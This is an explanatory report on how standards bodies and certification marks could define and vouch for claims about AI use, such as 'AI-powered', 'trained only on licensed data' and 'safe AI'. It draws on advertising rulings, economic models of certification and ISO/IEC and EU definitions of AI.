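# Industry Standards Bodies and Certification Marks for AI Terms and Claims about AI Use

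## How private bodies define terms and vouch for claims

Standards bodies are organisations, usually private, that settle technical questions for an industry through committees and votes. They publish the results as standards, which set definitions, requirements or test methods for repeated use, from the pitch of a screw thread to the grades of water resistance for a phone. A certification mark, such as the long-established Woolmark on a jumper, is a word or logo, protected by trademark law, that others may use only if they meet the owner's published standard. With a standard and a mark together, a private organisation can fix what a word means in trade and vouch for the sellers who use it. Several groups now want to do this for artificial intelligence, with terms such as "open source AI" and "human-made".

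Private bodies define the terms used in usage claims and vouch for the claims themselves. A usage claim is a public statement that a product or work uses AI, uses none, uses a stated kind or amount of it, or has a stated number of users. Sellers can make such a claim in a word or two, but working out what it means takes longer, as the case of one baby monitor shows.

### "AI-powered"

In December 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews American advertising for accuracy, ruled on claims about the Tiny Traveler Ai Classic, a camera and monitor sold by Horizon Brands. The company had advertised it as an "AI-Powered Smart Baby Monitor Solution" that could detect laughing and crying. NAD is an example of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and enforces them on itself without a legal duty to do so. According to its parent organisation, BBB National Programs (2025),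 NAD found the "AI-powered" claim supported because the camera contained an AI chip from a supplier called Kneron, and the company had chip documents and inspection reports to prove it. NAD found less support for the detection claims. Accuracy in internal tests was about 89% for laughing and 78% for crying, but NAD thought the testing too limited, and the face detection worked only when the infant was in frame and the camera was a certain distance away.

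So the label was true. According to *NAD Examines AI Claims*, the law firm Kelley Drye's reading of the decision, NAD also accepted the implied claim that the AI did the detecting. But parents couldn't learn from the label how often the monitor gets a cry wrong. The 78% figure also doesn't show whether the errors were missed cries or false alarms, a difference that matters to parents.

That parent also could not have checked whether there was any AI inside, because a shopper has only the box, not the chip documents that NAD had. Other sellers have used the term "AI" for much less. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that South Korea's competition regulator had found 20 suspect advertisements for appliances and electronics in a sweep of the big online marketplaces. Many of the advertisements applied an "AI" label to simple sensor-based automation. A case in the United States involves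 a different sort of claim, one made to investors. Prosecutors allege that a shopping app called Nate, which its founder pitched as AI, relied on contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere to type in the orders.

Some of this is lying and some is vagueness. In *Keep your AI claims in check*, a 2023 post for advertisers, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection regulator, called artificial intelligence an ambiguous term with many possible definitions, but certainly a marketing term. They also warned that using an AI tool to develop a product does not put AI in the product. Stradling's *AI Washing*, another law firm's note, adds that a company using somebody else's model in its workflow may find it easier to sell the result as its own AI than to explain the arrangement.

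AI washing means overstating or inventing the part that AI plays in a product or business. Regulators coined the term by analogy with "greenwashing", according to *AI Washing* (Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the International Trademark Association. The term has recently gained a second meaning. Fortune quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, using it in February 2026 for companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Certification marks on products don't address this second kind of claim, which is about a company's workforce.

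### Four kinds of usage claim

The baby monitor's label is a claim that the product uses AI. This is probably the easiest kind of usage claim to support because there is something to inspect. But someone must first decide how much AI is enough to justify the claim, and NAD accepted a single chip.

Some schemes cover claims that no AI was used. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, opened one for books, called "Human Authored", in early 2025. An inspector cannot confirm from a finished novel that no AI was used, so evidence has to come from the way the author worked, or from the author's word. The definition of "used AI" also needs care, because it may or may not cover a writer who ran a spelling checker.

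Other claims concern the kind or quality of the AI. Meta has long described its Llama models as open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which published a definition of open source AI in October 2024, disputes that description. The two sides can agree on every fact about what Meta released and still disagree about whether it is open source. "Agent" and "autonomous" are similarly open to dispute because both depend on how much a system does without a person, which is a matter of degree.

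Claims about quality are easier to check when the seller limits them to a specific task. BBB National Programs' National Advertising Division (NAD) also reviewed Dorel's bassinets with CryAssist, a technology that interprets a baby's cries. Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims* recounts that NAD looked at the model's training data, tests of the model on new data, and whether the model still worked in the bassinet. Dorel showed that the model could tell types of cry apart with about 92% accuracy, and that this figure held up in the product on sale, so NAD accepted the claim. The term "AI-powered" would have been equally true of Dorel's and Horizon's nursery products, since both contained AI.

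Companies also make claims about how many people use their AI products. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that its assistant, Meta AI, had reached a billion monthly users. The assistant is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so the number depends on whether Meta counts only people who type a question or also those who tap a suggestion or see a summary they didn't ask for. It also depends on the period, since a monthly count includes people a weekly count would miss. Investors care about such figures. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed settled charges over an AI start-up's alleged misstatements about, among other things, its existing customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

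### From the definition to the buyer

Suppose that Horizon Brands had wanted a certification mark for its box. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two large international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, provides the formal vocabulary for the process that would follow. It defines conformity assessment as showing that something fulfils stated requirements. This is usually a product, a process or an organisation, but the standard's list of examples also includes a claim, so the same process can apply to an advertising line.

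A standards body would begin by defining what "AI-powered" requires. It might decide that a trained model inside the product must perform the advertised function. (A committee could start from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary that ISO and IEC already have.) Such a definition doesn't include a method for checking a particular product, such as a baby monitor, so a scheme owner would have to turn it into a procedure. The scheme owner decides which products a certification scheme covers, which requirements apply and how to test for them. It usually also owns the mark and licenses it to the firms that pass.

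Horizon would then apply to a certifier, the body that checks the applicant and grants or refuses the certificate. The certifier would ask for much the same material as NAD did, and perhaps for a few monitors to take apart. Its check could be what ISO and IEC call verification or what they call validation. Verification confirms a claim about what has already happened or what tests have already shown, such as "detected 78% of cries in our trial". Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use, such as "will alert you when your baby cries", is plausible. A certificate for a claim about future use depends much more on judgement.

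Certifiers also need to be accredited, which means that an accreditation body formally checks that they are competent and impartial. The mark's audience, which includes parents, shops and perhaps an investor, sees only a small logo and none of the checking behind it.

In practice, one organisation can fill several of these roles. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a scheme owner can be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself. An accreditation body may draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners. A group of AI firms could therefore set up an association that writes the definition, owns the mark and picks the accreditor, and the arrangement would still fit the ISO/IEC definitions. This danger is called capture, the control of a rule-writing or checking body by those it is meant to judge. Firms can get a similar result by forum shopping,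 which means choosing the standards body or certifier most likely to give a favourable answer.

### Who does the checking

A firm that examines its own product and announces the result has carried out a first-party check. Horizon's internal tests were an example. ISO and IEC count an audit as first-party even when a consultant performs it on the firm's behalf and under its control. The formal statement that results from a first-party check is a supplier's declaration of conformity.

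A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in what is being checked, such as a retail chain that tests monitors before stocking them. ISO and IEC also count consumer groups and regulators who apply consumer-protection law as second parties, because both represent users' interests. Customers have good reason to be strict, but most individual buyers lack the means to run checks, and a big buyer may not share what it learns.

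In the strict sense, certification is a third party's statement, after a check, that something meets a standard. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. The Standards Portal, a reference site on standards, reserves both certification and accreditation for third parties. A company that prints "certified" based on its own tests is using the word in another sense, and ISO and IEC cannot stop it.

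A certifier can be independent without being impartial. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, independence means freedom from another's control, and impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes on a training slide that third parties have no interest in the sale between maker and buyer but do have a financial interest in the assessment. If applicants pay the fee, a certifier known for refusing certification may struggle to attract them.

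### What the law already does

False advertising is already illegal, but enforcement can come years after a claim is made, which is part of the reason for having private definitions and certification as well. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, said from 2019 to 2023 that its AI and machine learning used clients' data to choose investments. It claimed to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it described, and that Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its platform as offering expert AI-driven forecasts. Both firms settled in March 2024, more than four years after Delphia's earliest statements. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

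US authorities have since become more active, mostly using rules that predate the AI boom. In May 2026, DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted thirteen FTC AI-washing cases since 2024. Law firms' counts differ, and Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, puts more than a dozen in the previous year alone. Seven of the last eight cases on DLA Piper's list concerned claims made to other businesses, which suggests that professional buyers also have trouble recognizing misleading AI claims. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general use consumer-protection and advertising law against AI products, and Quinn Emanuel notes that some SEC actions now come with parallel criminal charges against company officers. Competitors can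 also sue over misleading AI claims.

US law requires a firm to have a reasonable basis for a claim when it makes it, and in June 2026 the Korean regulator proposed stating the same duty explicitly for claims about AI. Under that proposal, Chambers reports, the regulator could halt an advertisement if the advertiser fails to produce evidence on request. The proposal also covers claims about marks and certifications for new technology, so a firm displaying a mark would still need proof. But the authorities still ask for evidence only once the advertisement is running, and they may never ask.

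The definition of AI matters more in borderline cases than it did with Delphia, which lacked what it advertised under any definition. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a US court can presume that buyers were deceived when a product sold as "AI-powered" contains no AI component. If the seller instead used "smart", "adaptive" or a suggestive product name, a competitor who sues must prove what buyers understood, typically with a survey. An SEC advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define AI in what they tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. The Commission has not made that a rule, and if it did, each company would presumably supply its own definition.

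Fernandes and colleagues surveyed the law in Australia and New Zealand, Brazil, China, Europe and the United States. They concluded that existing law is generally adequate to curb abuses, though they acknowledged that AI has no uniform legal definition. These findings are compatible because a court can punish a false claim without giving shoppers a common definition for understanding true ones. Even a favourable ruling from NAD does little for buyers. NAD does not let advertisers use its press releases for promotion, so Horizon cannot say on its box that someone has reviewed the chip, which is the information a certification mark is meant to convey.

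Legislators and regulators can also define AI terms. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This definition binds everyone the law covers, but legislators wrote it to decide which systems the Act regulates, not what a seller may print on a box, and some cases remain unclear. Clyde & Co's *The fine print of AI hype* (2025) describes a Polish dispute, then before the EU's highest court, over whether software that assigns cases to judges is AI. A regulator can issue guidance more quickly than legislators can pass a law, but guidance can also be withdrawn more quickly. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* relays a report that the FTC had taken down at least three AI-related posts from an earlier leadership. Another option is to rely on the general ban on deception,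 which needs no revision when the technology changes but leaves each firm to guess what its customers will understand. A private body can choose a narrow definition, revise it at any time and check a product before it carries the body's mark. Its rules bind only firms that sign up, however, and it depends on a regulator or court to act when private enforcement fails against a firm that prints "AI-powered" without a mark or copies the mark without permission.

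## Deciding whether a private mark can work for a claim

The maker of a baby monitor knows whether it contains a trained model, but a parent in the shop does not. Economists call this asymmetric information. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that besides causing some bad purchases, it can drive good products off the market altogether.

Akerlof's example was used cars. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't see quality, so all cars sell at one price, p, and only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car for sale then has a quality of at most p/2, which buyers value at no more than three quarters of p. Nobody will pay p for it, and because this is true at every price, no cars sell.

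Akerlof counted this loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. He also listed institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences for doctors and barbers. A certification mark can similarly reduce it when the buyer does not yet know the seller's brand.

### What a mark does to prices

In an invented market, 100 products all carry the words "AI-powered". Fifty are genuine and worth 100 each to a buyer, and fifty are fakes worth 40 each. Buyers know these proportions but can't tell the products apart, so they pay the average, 70. If a genuine product costs 75 to make, its makers will eventually stop making it, and only the fakes will be left, selling at 40.

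Now a certifier offers to test products for 20 per application. It always passes a genuine product and passes a fake with probability q. If only genuine firms apply, buyers will pay 100 for a marked product and 40 for an unmarked one. A genuine firm keeps 80 after the fee, which is better than 70. A firm with a fake would pay 20 for a chance q of selling at 100 instead of 40. Its expected gain from applying is 60q − 20, which is positive only if q is more than one third.

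So the test doesn't have to be very good. Even if it would pass three fakes in ten, firms with fakes won't apply, because their expected gain of 18 is less than the fee of 20. A lower fee requires a better test. If the fee is 6, a firm with a fake gains by applying whenever 60q is more than 6, so the limit on q drops to one tenth. A badge that anyone can download has no fee and no check, so every firm uses it and the price goes back to 70.

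The certifier may prefer to operate above the limit. If the fee stays at 20 and q rises to 0.4, some firms with fakes apply. As more fakes pass, buyers pay less for the mark, until no more of these firms would gain by applying. This happens when 25 of the 50 fakes apply and 10 pass. The marked products are then 50 genuine and 10 fake, worth 90 on average, and a 0.4 chance of an extra 50 is worth exactly the fee of 20. Genuine firms keep 90 − 20 = 70, the same as with no mark. But the certifier has 75 applicants instead of 50, so its takings rise from 1,000 to 1,500. It earns more from a worse test without taking a bribe, even though buyers know how lax the test is.

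### How much a certifier will reveal

A certifier with no rivals can also raise its fee. Suppose it makes no mistakes and charges 50. A genuine firm then keeps 50, less than the 70 it got before the mark existed. But once the other genuine firms have joined, it would get 40 by staying out. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim likewise find that certification can leave a market worse off overall, mostly because of its effect on the market rather than the direct cost of testing.

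*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models what a monopoly certifier would choose to disclose. Sellers know their quality and can't change it, and the certifier can discover it. The certifier sets a flat fee and a rule for what to reveal, then follows the rule honestly. Lizzeri found that in a class of such markets, the most profitable rule is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimum, and that the certifier can still take a large share of the gains.

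In the invented market, the certifier could give its mark to every product worth at least 40, which is all of them, and charge just under 30. Buyers would learn nothing from the mark, so they would pay 70 for a marked product. But if they assumed that any unmarked product was a fake, a firm without the mark would get only 40, so every firm would pay for it. The certifier would collect nearly 3,000 without testing anything, about as much as it could get by sorting the products honestly and charging the highest fee genuine firms would accept. A mark that every firm in an industry displays may therefore be profitable without giving buyers any information.

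Lizzeri's result depends on the flat fee. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) showed that a certifier can earn the same profit while revealing everything if it can charge more for a better certificate. Regulators distrust such fees because they gave credit-rating agencies a reason to inflate ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–09. A flat fee removes that incentive, but in Pollrich and Strausz's model it also makes certificates vaguer.

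Competition between certifiers can help, since Lizzeri found that it can lead to full disclosure. In practice, firms can also improve their products to earn a mark. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) allowed for this in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* and found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to make good products, though quality is still lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

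### When honesty pays

The certifier in Lizzeri's model never lies, but *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) examines when a certifier would be tempted to. In Strausz's model, a new seller arrives each period with a product whose quality, from 0 to 1, only the seller knows. The certifier can take a fee to test the product perfectly, or take a bribe to give it a top grade without testing it. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product and never again trust a certifier that has lied.

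Honesty survives in this model if the largest bribe on offer is no bigger than the present value of all the honest profits the certifier would lose:

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

Here p is the fee, c is the cost of a test, and 1 − 2p is the share of sellers who would pay for an honest test. The weight the certifier gives to next period's money is δ, between 0 and 1. The fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier is λ, which is lower when the bribe has to be indirect, such as a consulting contract.

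Suppose tests cost nothing and the certifier receives the full value of any bribe. At a fee of 0.25, the certifier earns 0.125 per period and the largest bribe is 0.75, or six periods' profit. At a fee of 0.1, the profit is 0.08 and the largest bribe is 0.9, or more than eleven periods' profit. A lower fee therefore makes it harder to keep the certifier honest, and Strausz found that the safest fee can be even higher than the fee a monopolist would choose.

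Strausz also found that certifiers who share a market each have less future business to lose, so price competition pushes the market towards a single certifier. More certifiers can therefore mean more lying if certifiers are able to lie, although Lizzeri found that they can mean fuller disclosure if certifiers can't. A coarse certificate is not always a bad sign. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), found that a noisier disclosure rule can help a certifier stay credible when sellers offer bribes.

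The main concern is the assumption that buyers discover the truth by using the product. One of Strausz's own examples suggests how easily this assumption fails. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had done unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease), a problem nobody could have discovered by eating the beef.

### Shopping for a friendly certifier

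Firms can often choose who certifies them. Lerner and Tirole (2006) model this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. The owner of a product or technology picks a certifier, ranging from tough to sympathetic. The certifier studies the offering, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the offering, but its endorsement persuades more users.

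Owners of strong technologies can therefore go to a friendly certifier and make few concessions (cheap patent licences, for example), because users already think well of the product. Owners of weaker ones need a tough certifier and must concede more. Forum shopping seems harmless in Lerner and Tirole's model because users know how sympathetic each certifier is and discount its endorsement accordingly. They conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards. But a parent looking at two unfamiliar logos doesn't know which certifier is friendlier, so a firm could choose that one without the parent discounting its endorsement.

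Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested part of the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing and telecoms. They scored each body from 0 to 4 on how far it leaned towards technology owners, using signs such as an all-corporate membership, and from 0 to 2 on the concessions it required. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so bodies that leaned further towards technology owners tended to require fewer concessions, as the theory predicts. Bodies that insisted on royalty-free patent licences averaged 0.6 on the first score, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole acknowledge that the scores are crude. The members of these bodies are also mostly professionals who know one another's reputations, so shoppers would probably be worse at telling certifiers apart.

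### Insurers, observant buyers and chemical companies

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-safety tester, began in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, when electric wiring was new and dangerous. If UL passed unsafe equipment, those insurers could have to pay for a building that burned down. They could also penalize the makers of bad equipment by charging more to insure properties that contained it, or by refusing to insure them. Insurers investigate fires before they pay, so UL's errors tended to be discovered.

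The insurers' exposure to losses matters more here than how much detail the label gives. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, note that UL gives a pass or a fail and typically keeps the exact test results confidential, which is what Lizzeri's theory would predict of a certifier exploiting its power. But an underwriter deciding whether to cover a building may need little more than a yes or no. UL later came to depend on manufacturers' fees, and its testing business has been a listed company since 2024, so concern for its reputation now has to provide more of the incentive to test accurately that the insurers' losses once provided.

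Kosher certification had a worse start. In American cities in the early twentieth century, much of the meat that butchers sold as kosher was not kosher. In the 2013 book *Kosher*, law professor Timothy Lytton traces how private agencies built a system that buyers trust. The core customers are observant Jews who know the rules, care a great deal about them and pass on news of lapses. The agencies also watch one another because they rely on each other's certificates. An agency that certifies a biscuit, for example, relies on other agencies' certificates for the flavouring and the fat. If one agency becomes lax, the rest can stop accepting its certificates.

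This partly answers Strausz's worry about competition. The United States has hundreds of kosher agencies, although a few large ones dominate. An agency that lapses can lose its standing with the others as well as with buyers. Buyers can't taste a violation, just as the Germans couldn't taste whether a cow had been tested, so the agencies' checks on one another can catch lapses that buyers would miss. Many of the inspectors also regard the work as a religious duty, a motive that would be hard to reproduce in software certification.

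Neither insurers nor watchful buyers backed the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers created it in 1989, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

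King and Lenox measured the programme's effect on pollution. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

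Firms in the programme in 1990 were dirtier than others in their branches of the industry, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms found no statistically significant effect, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. It's safer to conclude that the programme did no measurable good than that it did harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so members could truthfully have advertised large cuts that the programme did not cause.

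Firms chose whether to join, which makes any comparison with non-members suspect. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by predicting membership from facts about a company's other plants. For example, pressure from a New Jersey regulator might push a company to join, but shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants outside the programme, and they later estimated the increase at about 15%.

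King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrasted it with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which could turn to a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The chemical association eventually made outside certification mandatory, from 2005. The trade magazine Quality Digest reported that by 2002 only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law already required, compared with 87% in 1988, and that there were calls for independent oversight. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) describes fierce arguments among members over the certification requirement. The poor results up to 2001 therefore come from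 the version without audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The association gives no figure for non-members, so this fall is no better evidence of the programme's effect than the larger one in the 1990s.

### Conditions for a credible mark

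The models and the histories point to five things to look for before trusting a mark, or before spending money to set one up.

- Someone can check the claim. All the models assume this, and the invented market shows that the check can be imperfect if the fee is high enough.
- Someone who loses from false marks can punish them, as the fire insurers could.
- The certifier has more to lose than to gain from a false pass. This is Strausz's condition, and it favours certifiers with many customers and a long future.
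- Outsiders can detect errors. If they can't, the certifier's reputation is never at risk, however valuable it is.
- Exclusion costs the firm something. Responsible Care threatened expulsion but never used it, and a firm that left could go on selling chemicals.

Exclusion and other penalties can partly make up for a weak test. In the invented market, with a fee of 6 and q at 0.4, a firm with a fake expects to gain 60 × 0.4 − 6 = 18 by applying. If the certifier published its refusals and each one cost the firm more than 30 in lost sales, the expected loss would exceed 0.6 × 30 = 18, and applying would no longer pay.

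Three histories are too few to prove that these conditions are sufficient, or that a mark needs all of them. But the two successful schemes met most of them, and early Responsible Care met hardly any. Its one advantage was that outsiders could measure pollution, thanks to a federal reporting law rather than the programme.

### Three claims about AI

The table applies the conditions to three claims that a seller might want to put on a product.

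| Condition | "AI-powered" | "Trained only on licensed data" | "Safe AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can check it | Yes, given a definition of AI | Yes, but only with the developer's records | Not as it stands |
| A loser can punish | Partly: competitors can | Yes: rights holders and business customers | Weakly: victims may be scattered or outside the sale |
| Certifier has more to lose than gain | Possible, with many small clients | Possible, with enough clients | Doubtful, with a few large clients |
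| Outsiders can detect errors | Often in devices, seldom in online services | Sometimes, from what the model outputs | They can find failures, but not show that the mark was wrong |
| Exclusion costs something | Little | A good deal, if customers require the mark | Little, unless insurers or public buyers require it |

"AI-powered" is the easiest of these claims to check, at least in a device, and perhaps the least worth certifying. It is harder to check for an online service. Customers of the shopping app Nate, for example, could see that an order had gone through, but not whether software or a contract worker had entered it. The bigger weakness is that a firm that fails the test can still print "AI-powered" on the box without the mark, and shoppers who see those words everywhere may not notice that the mark is missing. Competitors have a reason to complain, but those making equally loose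 claims may prefer to keep quiet.

The claim about licensed data looks more promising because authors, photographers and record companies know their own work, lose money if a developer has taken it without a license, and can sue. Business customers who fear being drawn into such a lawsuit have a reason to insist on a mark and to drop a supplier that loses it. Together, these groups could play a role similar to the one insurers played for UL.

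The claim is hard to prove, mainly because of the word "only". If a model reproduces a page from an unlicensed novel, that is evidence against the claim, but a model that never does so may still have trained on the novel. A certifier would need the full list of training data, the licences that go with it and some assurance that the list is complete. It would also have to trace data the developer got from others, including text written by another company's model, much as a kosher agency has to trace the flavouring in a biscuit. If the certifier sees only the list the developer chooses to show, the claim fails the first condition after all.

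A private mark can't work for a claim as broad as "safe AI", because nobody can test for safety without knowing which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by specialists from universities, companies and non-profits, found that early drafts of AI management standards either left the core meaning of "responsible" AI open or specified it in detail that didn't necessarily match what governments or societies want. The group thought governments rather than standards committees should settle such aims. It also found little demand for AI certification at the time, which suggests that a developer who was refused a mark would lose little.

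The problem is worse for advanced AI because only a few companies build the most capable models. A certifier that refused one of them could lose a large part of its income, and each could offer a lot for a favourable result. Outsiders do find failures, often within days of a model's release, but unless the standard sets a limit on failures, the certifier can reply that no system is perfect. With a narrower claim, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives dangerous chemical instructions in a named test, a laboratory could at least measure the rate and critics could dispute it.

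## Writing a definition that can be tested

A laboratory can't test whether a product deserves a mark until someone has defined the words on the mark. For technical terms, the best-known procedure is the one used by ISO and IEC. In May 2026, ISO told its committees that a single rulebook for both bodies would take effect on 5 October (ISO, 2026). The rulebook sets out each step from the first proposal to the published standard (ISO/IEC, 2026).

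### From proposal to publication

The voters are national standards bodies, one per country, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Those that have agreed to take part in a committee's work are its P-members (for "participating"), and their votes count for more.

A committee first votes on whether to start. The ballot normally lasts 12 weeks, and two thirds of the P-members voting must approve. At least four of them, or five in a larger committee, must also supply an expert. The experts then write a working draft. Once they agree on it, the committee's members usually get eight weeks or more to comment on a committee draft. Objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned.

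The draft then goes to an enquiry vote, in which every national body has 12 weeks to respond. It passes if at least two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 24 P-members vote, 17 for and 7 against. The draft has enough support among P-members, at 71%, but fails because 29% of all votes are against. If six national bodies outside the committee also vote in favour, the share against falls to 23% and the draft passes.

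A country that dislikes a definition has to either accept the whole document and send comments, or reject it and give technical reasons. It can't vote yes on condition that the committee changes the definition. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final draft usually goes out for a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Otherwise the standard can go straight to publication.

The consultation and the votes alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths. A project has 36 months to reach the final vote and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The central office cancels projects that miss the limit. Three years is therefore a fair guess for how long a new vocabulary takes.

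A committee that needs to publish quickly can issue a Publicly Available Specification instead of a full standard. A simple majority of the P-members voting can start one. The specification must not conflict with an existing international standard, but ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject. Two committees could therefore define the same term differently if no full standard covers it yet, and a seller could cite whichever definition suited its product.

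### The wider class and the difference

ISO's *Terminology work — Principles and methods* covers how to write a definition. The usual form names a wider class and then the features that distinguish the thing from the rest of that class. For example, a bassinet is a bed (the wider class) that is small, high-sided and meant for a baby's first months (the difference). Without "first months", the definition would also include cots. Unified Compliance's *Craft the definition to reflect the concept system in which the term* quotes the ISO rule behind this form, that a definition must give the essential characteristics and so distinguish one concept from others.

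Another rule matters more for certification. A definition may not contain a requirement, according to a copy of the drafting rules from Metanorma, a software project for publishing standards. For example, a committee can't define a bassinet as a bed that must hold nine kilograms. It has to put the load limit in a separate clause or in another standard.

This keeps definitions usable in many documents, but it also means a definition written to ISO's rules never includes a pass mark, which a scheme owner has to write separately.

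### What counts as an AI system

ISO and IEC's main AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. "Engineered system" is the wider class, and the rest of the definition is meant to distinguish AI systems from other engineered systems.

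The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used similar wording in 2019. In 2023 it dropped the condition that people define the objectives, and its definition now depends on whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words. Its preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

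The table applies all three definitions to a spam filter, a spreadsheet formula and a chatbot. The filter and the chatbot each appear twice, because products with the same name can work in very different ways.

| Product | ISO/IEC 22989 | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter with a hand-written list of banned words | Yes | Arguable | No |
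| Spreadsheet formula that adds 5% to last year's sales to forecast next year's | Yes, read literally | No, on the natural reading | No |
| Chatbot built on a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that picks from scripted replies | Yes | Arguable | No |

Even a spreadsheet formula that produces a forecast meets every part of the ISO/IEC definition, because people engineered it and someone set its objective. A note to the definition mentions techniques related to artificial intelligence, but only as something the system "can" use. The vocabulary also defines artificial intelligence as research and development on AI systems, so relying on the note makes the definition circular.

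The word "infers" excludes the formula, since a person decided exactly how to calculate the answer. It is less help with a spreadsheet function that fits a straight line to ten years of sales and extends it, because that function does work something out from the data. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 deal with such cases by putting ordinary spreadsheets and very simple statistical predictions outside the Act, which shows how much a definition can depend on later guidance.

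The same ISO/IEC vocabulary defines "autonomous" so narrowly that hardly any product on sale could qualify, although its definition of "AI system" could cover almost any software. In everyday advertising, "autonomous" means that a machine works without somebody steering it. Under the standard, an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal or intended area of use without outside control. A driverless taxi that cannot switch itself from carrying passengers to delivering parcels is therefore only automated.

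### Why a vocabulary doesn't settle an advertising claim

ISO/IEC 22989 exists to help people write other standards and understand one another. A broad definition does little harm for those purposes, because engineers discussing a system usually know what is inside it. The standard's introduction also expresses the hope that shared concepts will help buyers compare products, but a definition that covers nearly all products gives buyers little help.

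The Korean regulator objected to appliances that were labelled "AI" but contained only simple sensor-based automation. A baby monitor that sounds an alarm whenever a room gets louder than a set level generates a decision for an objective that people have set, so its maker could cite an international standard to defend an "AI" label. But few parents have read the standard, and claims are generally judged under advertising law by what buyers understand them to mean, so the regulator would still have a good case.

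The definition also doesn't cover what "powered" means in "AI-powered". A baby monitor could use a trained model to adjust the brightness of the picture and a plain loudness trigger to detect crying. The monitor would contain an AI system under any of the three definitions, but a parent who bought it for the crying alarm would have reason to complain.

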